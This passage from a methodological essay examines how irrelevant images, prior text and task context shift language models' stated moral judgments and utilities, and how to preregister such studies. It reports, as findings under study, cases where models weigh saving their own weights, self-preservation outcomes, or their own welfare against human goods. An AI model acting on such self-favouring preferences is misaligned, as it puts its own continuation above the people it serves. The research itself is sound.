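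Photographs chosen for the word tended to raise ratings, whereas photographs chosen for other words usually made ratings less accurate without consistently raising or lowering them. The comparison therefore separates general disruption from the effect of a picture that seems to match the question. In a parallel study with 50 people and 500 words, people also gave higher ratings when they saw a matching photograph, but their ratings didn't become less accurate in general, as the models' did. Telling Qwen2.5-VL that the image might be irrelevant reduced its errors on hard-to-picture words. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure values, but their design would suit moral questions well.

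### Controls for an image study

For the hit-and-run, a researcher could start with a photograph of a street strewn with garbage and work backwards to no image at all. The clean street in this table is the same photograph with the garbage edited out, and the scrambled street is that clean photograph cut into small tiles and rearranged. The results are invented:

| Condition | Probability of helping | What the change from the row above reflects |
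|---|---|---|
| No image | 96% | |
| Blank image | 93% | having an image at all |
| Scrambled street | 93% | colour and detail |
| Clean street | 92% | a recognisable scene |
| Street with garbage | 90% | the garbage |

A comparison with no image would attribute 6 points to the garbage, when only 2 of them come from it. It would also help to include an unrelated neutral photograph, perhaps of a blank wall, because a street scene might seem to show where the accident happened. The study also needs many pairs of street photographs, just as it needs more than ten stories. Editing can leave visible traces, so the researcher could add garbage to half of the original photographs and remove it from the other half.

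The researcher also has to check that the model recognises what the pictures show. Yoshida and colleagues confirmed beforehand that all their models could identify the emotion in each emoji. Without this check, if a model responds similarly to kind and selfish pictures, as LLaMA-3.2 did, the researcher can't tell whether the difference had no effect or the model failed to recognise it.

Finally, the model must still be able to do the task in every condition. Ong tried to remove the effect of the coloured tables by hiding some of the image tokens from Pixtral. The effect stopped being significant only when 90% of the tokens were hidden, and by then the model could no longer read the payoffs. Measuring only the colour effect would have made this look like a successful fix.

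For a moral question, the researcher can ask the model about the facts of the case. Asking before the model chooses may change its choice, as writing down the position did for Hasani Balyani's model, but if the question comes afterwards, the model may look up a fact that it hadn't used. A better test is to vary a relevant fact, such as whether a paramedic has arrived, under every image condition. Suppose the paramedic's arrival lowers the probability of helping by 30 percentage points with no image, but by only 10 with either the clean street or the garbage. Then both pictures have made the model less responsive to the paramedic's arrival, so the effect isn't specific to the garbage.

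## Comparing unrelated text with a change of task

We can compare the effect of the garbage photograph with that of the paramedic's arrival, or with that of a change in *deployment context*, the larger task a model is doing when it makes a choice, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Suppose the photograph lowers the probability of helping by 2 percentage points. That effect is minor if switching the task to writing a Reddit post moves the probability by 20 points, but if the switch also moves it by 2, the photograph matters as much as the change of task.

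This comparison combines two studies. One put unrelated text before questions about preferences and reported stable answers. The other kept the questions the same but changed the task, and reported large differences.

### How pairwise choices become utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between two possible outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models could reply only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and presented the options in both orders.

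They then gave every outcome a *utility*, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because answers vary, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The language model is treated as if it drew one number from each curve and picked the outcome with the higher number. The probability that it prefers x to y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

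Suppose a cure for Alzheimer's disease has a mean utility of 2.0, a kayak has 0.5, and a gift of $10 has 0.3, and every σ is 1. The formula predicts that the model picks the cure over the kayak 86% of the time, the kayak over the $10 56% of the time, and the cure over the $10 89% of the time. If the model picked the $10 over the cure half the time, these utilities would fit its choices badly. Mazeika and colleagues took a good fit as evidence of coherent preferences, and found that the fit was better for more capable models.

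Utilities also yield exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the researchers fitted a curve for N units,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

and worked out how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. The logarithm makes such figures sensitive. If a is 1 for both goods, a tenfold exchange rate needs a gap of 2.3 between their values of b, and widening that gap by 0.7 would double the rate.

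### A programming log before the question

The test with unrelated text used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The prompt began with a programming problem, some code and the model's attempted fix, and ended with the usual question. In one example, the model chose between saving a child from terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from permanent deletion. In both models, the utilities measured with the programming material correlated strongly with those measured without it.

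A programming log is a good irrelevant input because a bug in plotting software is no reason to care more or less about a child. But the log is also unemotional, so the result gives little evidence of how upsetting stories or pictures would affect a model's expressed values.

A high correlation is also easy to get when the outcomes differ as widely in value as a kayak and an asteroid. In the three-outcome example, suppose the log lowers the kayak's utility from 0.5 to 0.1. The model would then prefer the $10 to the kayak, but the correlation between the old and new utilities would still be 0.98. Mazeika and colleagues compared their correlations with those for randomly generated utilities, a baseline that almost any consistent ranking would exceed.

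Another of their tests gives a sense of scale by having a model answer as different politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The measure can therefore detect a large, relevant change, but smaller changes are still possible when the correlation is near 1.

The researchers also revealed the log in ten stages and tracked seven randomly chosen outcomes. For GPT-4o-mini, the slopes of the trend lines ranged from −0.06 to 0.07, which they call minimal drift. If those slopes are per stage, the steepest adds up to about 0.6 units over the whole log. With σ at 1, that would shift a 50/50 choice to 67/33. Some of this drift could be chance, but it may not be negligible for close decisions.

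### Ranking countries in five contexts

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or in a neutral condition with only the question. The task was named in a line before the options, and a line after them instructed the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. Two experiments of roughly equal size produced over 1.2 million choices.

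In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective: better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, were more objective. The models compared every pair of countries 20 times in each order and each context.

For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether choices differed between each pair of contexts. Of the 300 tests, 111 (37%) were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Claude had the most, with 33 of 60, and the smaller Llama had the fewest, with 15.

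They also measured the effects of rewording the two context lines and of changing the temperature, but only in Llama-70B:

| What changed | Significant tests | Average move, out of 15 places | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (0 to 0.8 instead of 1) | 8 of 150 (5%) | 0.20 to 0.54 | 0.976 to 0.993 |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0.36 | 0.985 |
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) | 1.03 | 0.924 |

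The 5% for temperature is the rate of false positives expected from a test at the 5% significance level. The 10% for wording could also be chance, because 30 independent tests would produce three or more false positives about one time in five. But a separate test of each country's rank, corrected for multiple testing, suggests that wording has some effect. It found significant changes in 8.9% of cases for wording and 35.6% for context.

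The average move of 1.03 places for context covers only the subjective traits, so it somewhat exaggerates the gap between context and wording. On those traits alone, the published correlations for wording average 0.98, compared with 0.924 for context, so context still clearly mattered more in this model. We can't tell whether the same ratio holds for Claude, which might also be more sensitive to paraphrases.

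Context also shifted the models' rankings in a consistent direction. An earlier audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham had concluded that ChatGPT favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues measured this preference as the gap between the average ranks of southern and northern countries, which is 7.5 places if every northern country ranks above every southern one. On the subjective traits, Llama-70B's gap was 2.7 places in the neutral condition and 0.7 in the vlog. Rewording the prompt changed the gap by at most 0.33 places. Relative to their own averages, all five models favoured southern countries more in the vlog and northern countries more in the neutral condition.

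The share of significant tests is a poor guide to the size of these effects. When Llama-70B had to answer without reasoning, the number of significant tests rose from 22 to 41 of 60, but the difference between the neutral and vlog gaps fell from 2.0 places to 1.0. Its answers had become more consistent, so the tests could detect smaller differences.

Claude's results for life expectancy are a more extreme case. Six of the ten tests were significant, but for 104 of the 105 pairs of countries, Claude named the same country in every context, counting only answers that were the same in both orders. All six significant results must therefore come from the remaining pair, Saudi Arabia and the United States, whose life expectancies are very similar.

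### Whether the vlog gives a reason to answer differently

The task is irrelevant to a question about life expectancy, because the correct answer is the same in an essay and a video. It could easily matter when the model chooses a country by its vibes, because someone scripting a vlog wants a country that viewers will enjoy watching, and the prompt asks the model to choose as part of writing that script. The vlog also makes the model write in the first person as the user, which is close to assigning it a persona.

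Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. Their finding still matters to anyone who quotes a model's ranking of countries, because the ranking holds only for the kind of task that produced it, but the finding is not evidence that irrelevant inputs distort judgment.

It does complicate the choice of baseline. Responses in the neutral condition used formal, essay-like reasoning and often differed more from responses in the other contexts than those did from each other. A bare question is therefore also a context, and a distractor study that uses one might find a different effect in another context.

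### Utilities in five contexts

The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes in six domains, including human life, money, animals and self-preservation. The models judged all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order. Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities separately for each context, always setting the utility of "no change" to zero.

The overall rankings stayed close, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. With 50 outcomes, that corresponds to a root-mean-square move of four places. The plain average was 2.5 places, which is lower because root-mean-square gives extra weight to large moves. Judged by overall correlation, changing the task appears to shift the rankings almost as little as a programming log does.

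The ranks of individual outcomes showed more change. For 60.8% of the outcomes, the rank changed significantly between at least one pair of contexts. But each outcome was compared across ten pairs, so the share of individual comparisons that were significant, 21.9%, is a more direct measure.

Many of the rank changes were among outcomes with similar utilities. The human-life domain has 14 outcomes, each a death averted or a healthy year of life added in one of seven world regions. Someone who values these lives about equally will rank them almost arbitrarily, and a tiny change in utility can then move an outcome several places. Outcomes with few others close to them in utility, such as nuclear war, hardly moved.

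Trhlik and colleagues also list self-preservation among the unstable domains. That domain contains only four outcomes, and three of the five models ranked them in the same order in every context. Most of the evidence of instability comes from Mistral.

Some of the changes would matter to a safety researcher. In the school essay, for six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death. It did so for two regions in the vlog and none in the other contexts. A school essay might reasonably give more weight to broad social risks, so this context isn't clearly irrelevant either.

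### Testing the 2.47-fold figure

Trhlik and colleagues' most striking conclusion is that exchange rates between outcomes depend on context. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The median of these quotients was 1.69 for the smaller Llama and 3.68 for Claude, and the five models' medians averaged 2.47.

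The largest of five estimates divided by the smallest exceeds 1 even when nothing has changed, because every estimate contains some error. If the errors in the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve, the typical result is

largest / smallest ≈ exp(2.26 × s),

where s is the standard deviation of the errors, so that 0.1 means an error of about 10%. Chance alone would then give these results:

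| Typical error in each exchange rate | Typical largest / smallest |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 1.6 |
| 40% | 2.5 |

Trhlik and colleagues also report a smaller figure, a typical change of 1.55-fold between two contexts. Five random draws with a scatter of about 40% would produce both 1.55 and roughly 2.4, so the two figures describe much the same spread. The second is larger because it compares the extremes.

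The paper's appendices on utilities don't include a repeat measurement within one context, which would directly show how much of that scatter is chance. The rewording and temperature controls cover only the country rankings. One could still estimate the chance level from the published choices by resampling the answers from a single context five times, fitting utilities to each sample, and calculating the same largest-to-smallest ratio.

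Without reasoning, Qwen's median fell to 1.36. That figure includes the effects of both chance and context, so the effect of chance must have been small in that version. (The appendix compares 1.36 with 2.47, but Qwen's figure in the main results is 2.33.) Trhlik and colleagues infer that reasoning amplifies the effects of context, but reasoning also makes answers noisier, as they found with the countries, and noise would raise this ratio too. Each outcome appears in 980 answers per context, so errors as large as 40% seem unlikely for outcomes with utilities far from zero. I would guess that much of the 2.47 is real, but nobody can say how much without the missing comparison.

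The ratios are also unreliable when a utility is near zero. Suppose saving 100 dogs has a utility of 2 and receiving $1 has a utility of 0.1, which makes the dogs worth 20 times as much. If the dollar's utility falls to 0.05, the ratio doubles to 40, although hardly any choices would change. If the utility falls to −0.1, the dollar has become undesirable, but the ratio is 20 again because the calculation ignores signs. Utilities near zero probably explain the extreme results, such as Mistral's 156-fold change at the 95th percentile.

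The choice of zero matters even for large utilities. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, so their ratio is 2. If a new context makes the status quo 1 unit less attractive and changes nothing else, resetting "no change" to zero makes the utilities 3 and 2, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Mistral's choices strongly disfavored the status quo in the Reddit context, which would have altered all its exchange rates there.

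The results for money and human life are more trustworthy, because they compare lives with $1 million or $100 million, whose utilities should be well away from zero. The largest exchange rate was typically 1.89 times the smallest, and rates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4 between two contexts. Without reasoning, Qwen's ratio of largest to smallest was still 1.79.

None of this directly tests the claim about American and Japanese lives. Mazeika and colleagues used fitted curves to calculate an exchange rate, the number of lives of one kind that equal one life of another, which is different from a ratio of utilities. Their robustness checks don't settle the claim either, because they report correlations between utilities, which can stay high even when an exchange rate doubles.

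### Beliefs after debate, reading and research

Deployment context can also build up over a long conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to do, and asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety requests, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs. When the other model used facts to persuade it, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of them.

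Arguments against a position are relevant by design. A model that changes its mind after hearing them may be gullible or reasoning well, and we can't tell which from the percentage. The safety requests were also selected from those that two models had answered in opposite ways, which probably favours borderline cases that flip easily.

In a calmer version, six models read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or researched the same topics online. They answered 51 political questions before and after. These are the shares of stated beliefs that changed:

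| Model | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |

The main results include no condition in which the models answered twice with nothing in between, so every figure contains some chance disagreement. The research column gives a rough upper limit on that disagreement. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so chance can't plausibly explain its 13.5% after reading. Grok's 27.2% after reading is also far above its research figure. For GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek, the reading figures are only about 1 to 2 points higher than the research figures, and much of both could be chance.

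In one part of the study, Geng and colleagues came closer to testing unrelated text by removing from the reading material the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each question. Grok's beliefs still changed in 83% to 90% of cases after conservative texts, compared with 90% when the texts were complete. The researchers conclude that the broader framing of the text causes the shift more than specific information about the topic does.

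That is plausible, but the remaining text was still relevant. A long conservative book is still conservative with 200 sentences missing, and a model can infer what its author would say about gun control. The percentages also appear to rest on only 30 comparisons each, so their margins of error are wide. The researchers could have used a cookbook of the same length to test whether reading alone changes beliefs.

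### Who asks, and how

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test in which the wording of the request and the identity of the person asking could both matter. According to *Section 5*, an online summary of the card's model welfare chapter, the model chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 invented tasks. Its preferences correlated at 0.73 to 0.89 across most versions of the question, but the correlation fell to 0.48 when the prompt asked which task would be most helpful.

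That change is relevant because asking what someone wants to do is different from asking what would help most. The lower correlation is partly reassuring because it shows that the measure responds when the question's meaning changes.

In another test, the model chose between a measure for its own welfare, such as forming lasting relationships, and a small gain in helpfulness. It chose the welfare measure 83% of the time when the prompt said the question came from a welfare team, and 59% of the time when it didn't. If the prompts were otherwise the same, at least 24% of the model's choices changed. According to the summary, the model answers inconsistently 8% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

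Who is asking also matters. A welfare team could plausibly act on the answer. Its involvement suggests that the model may put its own interests forward, and might also hint at the answer the team hopes for. Later models may have varied in their sensitivity to this framing. The LessWrong post *fable and mythos model welfare* describes Mythos's answers in welfare interviews as reasonably robust to framing, though less so than those of Claude Opus 4.8.

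### Testing both changes in one experiment

The programming log and the vlog script differ in more than relevance. The programming task was already finished when the question about preferences was asked, whereas choosing between countries was part of writing the script. Either difference could explain why one study emphasised stability and the other change. The studies also used different models and measures.

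A researcher could separate the two explanations by putting the hit-and-run into four prompts:

| | The question follows a finished task | The choice is part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | The model fixes a bug, then says what it would do | The model codes a game and decides what the driver does |
| Vlog | The model scripts a video about hiking, then says what it would do | The model scripts a video in which the speaker says what they would do |

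If the answers change only in the right-hand column, the model is probably fitting its choice to the text it is writing, as a novelist might. If the hiking script changes what the model says afterwards, the result is much closer to the effect claimed in distractor studies, because a video about hiking gives no reason to abandon an injured stranger. A fifth prompt can then place the photograph of garbage before the same question, with every prompt repeated exactly to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

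## Fixing the analysis in advance and repeating the test

An experiment with five prompts, several models and two or three ways of reading the answers gives a researcher dozens of chances to find a shift. If the paper reports only the most striking result, readers can't tell whether it arose by chance. Psychologists faced the same problem, and their main remedies were preregistration and the *registered report*, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

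### Positive results with and without a fixed plan

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is too high to come from honest reporting alone, because studies with 80% power, a common target, would support only 80% of their hypotheses even if every hypothesis were true.

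Part of the gap could arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, or for repeating findings they doubt. But according to the preprint *An excess of positive results*, leaving out direct replications raises the 44% only to 50%. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that in sport and exercise science, 54% of all hypotheses were supported in registered reports and 79% in comparable articles. The study included only ten registered reports, though, and the gap for first hypotheses alone (70% and 86%) was not statistically significant.

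The evidence for ordinary preregistration, without a promise of publication, is much weaker. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, and found almost the same share of positive results in both groups (69% and 68%). The preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 participants compared with 537. A modest benefit is still possible, because the 99% confidence interval for the rate of positive results in preregistered studies runs from about 55% to 79%.

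Registered reports may do better because researchers can publish them whatever the results. Researchers who run ordinary preregistered studies still benefit from a positive result, and they often depart from their plans. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 300 plans with the published papers and found inconsistencies in the variables, procedures and statistical models, which the researchers often didn't disclose. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* cites a finding that researchers failed to report all their planned hypotheses for about half of preregistered psychology experiments. It also describes evidence from economics that sufficiently detailed plans reduce *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one is significant.

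### What a plan can't fix

Planning an analysis in advance doesn't improve a badly designed test. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* argues that a test is only as informative as the link between the theory and the statistics, and that preregistration does little to strengthen that link. Even if Saim and Jiang had preregistered every detail of their emotion study, a narrator's remorse would still have been relevant to the moral question. Preregistration does make the distinction between planned and unplanned analyses clearer, according to *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*.

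Maziarz raises a different problem, called *pre-hacking*. Journals reward novel results, and small changes in design can alter a result. A researcher can therefore register the design that seems most likely to produce something new, then follow the plan faithfully. This is a greater risk with language models than with people, because the researcher can find that design by testing it before registering the plan.

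Even advocates of preregistration have misreported it. In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper that credited preregistration and similar reforms with a high replication rate. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, quotes the retraction notice in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind the title's claim, although they wrote that they had. Readers should therefore compare any paper described as preregistered with its registration.

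### Twenty tests in an afternoon

A researcher studying the garbage photograph might try five models and four wordings of the question, which makes 20 tests. Suppose the photograph has no effect in any of them. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Requiring p < 0.0025 (0.05 / 20) brings the chance of at least one false positive back down to about 5%, but readers can apply that correction only if they know about all 20 tests. Tests that share scenarios and models aren't fully independent, which usually lowers the 64% somewhat. But a researcher who can also change the temperature, the picture and the scoring rule could easily run more than 20 tests. Maziarz describes a simulation of psychology experiments in which five common choices raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

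Collecting more answers reduces chance variation, but each combination of model and wording may still have a small shift of its own. Suppose these shifts follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The largest of the 20 will be about 5.6 points on average, and it will reappear whenever someone reruns the same prompts on the same model. That shift is real for that combination, but it isn't evidence of what garbage photographs do in general.

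Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can matter. The experiment tested *anchoring*, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from below zero to above 1 on an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

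A researcher could select versions from three model families and report that language models consistently show a human-like bias, or select versions that show no bias. The range somewhat exaggerates this freedom because some options, such as the distance of the number, change the treatment.

### A registration form for model experiments

Vaccaro proposes a template that researchers complete on a public registry before collecting data. It asks for

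- the exact model version, the access date, the sampling settings and the full text of every prompt;
- the pilot history, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried and whether early results influenced the hypothesis;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it, along with the prompt and version of any judge model;
- the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers;
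- every model, wording and setting in any robustness check, with a commitment to report all the results.

The plan can include choices that depend on a pilot, as long as the researcher writes down the rule for making them in advance. One of Vaccaro's examples is to add 500 tokens of context if a pilot's accuracy is below 20%.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. This is a reply to some economists, who have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone can run it again. Publishing the code isn't enough, because it lets others rerun the final version but doesn't reveal the earlier ones.

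The main weakness is that a researcher can run the whole study in private, find the version that works and then register it as new. The template asks for the pilot history and a statement that data collection hasn't begun, but Vaccaro acknowledges that researchers can lie. A dated record is meant to make lying riskier, especially if researchers also share their raw outputs.

Vaccaro didn't test whether studies that use the template are more reliable. The paper also overstates the evidence from psychology. It cites the comparison of 193 matched pairs as showing that preregistered studies have more null results, but the comparison didn't show this.

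### Registering a study for the next model

A private trial run is impossible if the model doesn't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, build a procedure on this fact:

1. The researcher settles the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. The researcher registers them, together with a rule for which future models qualify.
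3. The researcher waits for the first qualifying model.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model.

The rule for selecting models has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might list model families, set a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score, and specify how many invalid answers disqualify a model.

Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

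The team tried 11 configurations, some with leading instructions, on 20 models from four companies. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. The team then checked whether the same configuration produced a false effect on the next model released. The last column below comes from counting the paper's full results.

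| Task | False effects | Repeated on the next model | False effects among all valid results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 6 (26%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 12 (27%) | 24% |

The procedure would therefore have stopped about three quarters of the false effects. But for the food diaries, a configuration that had produced a false effect on one model was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next. Many of these false effects were probably due to chance, since a model that guessed at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Registering a configuration before testing the next model removes the advantage a researcher gains by searching, but a lenient threshold will still let chance results through.

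The team also followed its own procedure, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Six of the seven configurations that had produced false effects on the previous model did not do so on Grok. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from roughly 49% to 97%.

The procedure seems to have little downside. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for a qualifying model. When the researchers built a real effect into the food diaries, testing on the next model detected it about as often as repeating the test on the same model. Waiting for a newer model without registering offers much less protection, because four of the six models released after the registration produced a false effect in at least one configuration.

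Some loopholes remain. A researcher could file many private registrations and reveal only the successful one, although some registries block near-duplicates or eventually make every registration public. Staff at an AI company may also have access to a model before its release.

A more basic difficulty for a distractor study is that the effect of a garbage photograph may itself differ between models. Thomas and colleagues didn't have this problem because they used models to count AI-written reviews, and the number of reviews is the same whichever model counts them. But if Llama-3.2-3B shows a shift after a distractor and the next model doesn't, the original result could still be correct for Llama. Registering for the next model therefore suits a claim about language models in general. For a claim about one existing model, a researcher could register the analysis first and have someone else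 write the stories afterwards.

### Separating development from the main test

Researchers often need several attempts to write a prompt that works, so a plan that fixes everything at the start may lock in a poor prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* addresses this with two registrations. The first covers how the researcher will develop and check the measure. Once the measure passes those checks, the researcher registers the main experiment before collecting its data. If the plan turns out to be flawed, the researcher can change the analysis but must also report the original version.

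The workflow also includes a *multiplicity plan*, which lists the few comparisons that will decide the question and the method of correcting for testing more than one. One option is Holm's method. With three comparisons, the researcher checks the smallest p-value against 0.05/3, the next against 0.05/2 and the largest against 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Any comparison not listed in the plan is exploratory.

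The plan can also set a rule for when to stop collecting answers. For example, the researcher might continue until the confidence interval for the average extends no more than 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. Because this rule depends on precision, the researcher can't stop as soon as the result becomes significant.

The workflow's worked example is similar to a distractor study. It is about whether a story about individualism or collectivism changes how a model describes itself. The example contains no data, so it doesn't test whether the workflow makes findings more reliable.

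### A sample preregistration

This is a short registration for the claim that unpleasant, unrelated stories make a model's moral judgments harsher. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | After an unpleasant story, the model judges other people's acts more harshly than after a neutral version of the same story. |
| Models | Main test: one open model, with its exact checkpoint. Follow-up: the first model released after registration that meets the attached rule. |
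| Stimuli | 100 new stories, each in two versions that differ in one detail, such as whether a station smells of urine or floor polish. 200 acts: 100 disputed, 50 plainly wrong and 50 plainly good. Thirty blind raters have read every story with a sample of the acts, and no story remains if more than three raters saw a reason to answer differently. |
| Controls | No story; exact repeats of every condition; a relevant fact, such as that the person acted by accident. |
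| Measure | Agreement from 1 to 5 with "This was wrong" and, in a separate conversation, "This was acceptable". Harshness is the first rating minus the second, divided by two. |
| Smallest effect of interest | A rise of 0.1 points in harshness. |
| Analysis | The average difference in harshness between unpleasant and neutral versions, with a 95% confidence interval from a mixed-effects model that treats both stories and acts as samples. This is the only confirmatory test for each model. |
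| Exclusions | Ask again once after an unreadable answer or refusal, then leave it out. Draw no conclusion if more than 5% of answers are missing in either condition. |
| Result in favour | The whole interval is above 0.1. |
| Result against | The whole interval is below 0.1, even if it is above zero. |
| Pilot history | Every prompt, model and story tried so far, with the results. |

The *smallest effect of interest* is the smallest shift that would matter for the claim. Here it is 0.1 points, which equals one rating in ten moving by one point on each statement. Another researcher might choose a different value, but has to choose it before seeing the data. Without such a value, any shift above zero could count as a success.

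A rise of 0.04 points, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.07, would be statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but it would count against the claim because the shift is too small. A rise of 0.12 with an interval from 0.06 to 0.18 would be inconclusive. If a pilot suggests a standard error of 0.03 points, the study has about a 91% chance of producing a result against the claim if the true shift is zero, and the same chance of producing one in its favour if the true shift is 0.2.

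The registration should also state how to interpret the results for the plainly good acts. If harshness rises as much for them as for the disputed acts, the researcher shouldn't describe the model as having stricter moral standards.

### What each kind of repeat establishes

"Replication" can mean several different things in a study of models, and each answers a different doubt.

| Kind of repeat | What a matching result establishes |
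|---|---|
| Exact rerun of the same prompts on the same model | The original numbers weren't a fluke of sampling or a copying error. |
| New stimuli | The shift extends beyond the original stories or pictures. |
| New measure | The shift doesn't depend on one question format or scoring method. |
| New model | The shift occurs in at least one other model. |
| Independent team | The result doesn't depend on the original team's habits, hidden choices or hopes. |

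An exact rerun is the easiest way to repeat the test and the least informative. Thomas and colleagues point out that a configuration chosen because it gave the desired answer may well give that answer again. A rerun is worth doing first, though, because if it fails, there's little point in trying the other ways.

A second model from the same company is probably a weaker test than one from another company, because it may share training data and methods with the first. Lin warns that differences in architecture and training can make models behave differently on the same task. Getting the same result on a second model therefore supports a claim about those two models, but many more are needed to support a claim about language models in general.

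An independent team can carry out any of the other four kinds of repeat. Independence matters because in social priming, most repeats that included an original author succeeded and none of the independent ones did. But a team that changes the stories, the measure and the model at once will learn little from a failure, because any of the changes could explain it. It is better to start with the original materials and change one thing at a time.

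### Retired and silently updated models

Companies retire models, which makes an exact rerun impossible, and they update models without changing the name. The workflow cites a study that found substantial changes in GPT-4's performance on several benchmarks between March and June 2023. The name "GPT-4" therefore doesn't adequately identify what a researcher tested, and a paper should give the dated version and the dates of data collection. Running a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the study would also help detect an update in between.

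Once a developer retires a model, a new team can test only its successors. If the shift doesn't appear in a successor, nobody can tell whether the original result was wrong or the newer model is different. Including at least one open model avoids this, because anyone can keep a copy of its parameters. For closed models, the researcher should publish every prompt and raw answer so that others can at least redo the scoring and statistics.

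If a program returns a saved answer whenever it receives an identical prompt, exact repeats will agree perfectly and the chance disagreement will appear to be zero. According to the workflow, the major providers didn't do this at the time of writing, but researchers' own tools might. The workflow suggests either turning off saved answers or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. A distractor study should turn them off, because the identifier would itself be a task-irrelevant input.

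### Partial repeats of the distractor studies

Two later studies reuse parts of the earlier experiments. Kilov and colleagues used Shaw and colleagues' stories but didn't ask for verdicts, and Trhlik and colleagues used Mazeika and colleagues' method but without the programming log. Neither study replicates the original closely enough to confirm or overturn its figures.

Shaw and colleagues' test of everyday situations is probably the best candidate for a close replication, because all four models shifted strongly even compared with neutral stories. A new team could rerun the original prompts on the three open models, then replace the ten negative and ten neutral stories with matched pairs. If unpleasantness causes the shift, most of the shift should remain with the new stories.

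## What a confirmed shift would show about a model's values

Suppose a new team repeats Shaw and colleagues' test with matched pairs of stories and finds that the unpleasant versions still make models judge other people more harshly. Suppose also that the shift is larger than chance disagreement, persists when the questions are reversed, and appears in several models. The team would then know that unpleasant text causes the shift, but not why. A model could be picking up the tone of whatever it has just read, or it could care less about strangers after reading something unpleasant, and these are different problems.

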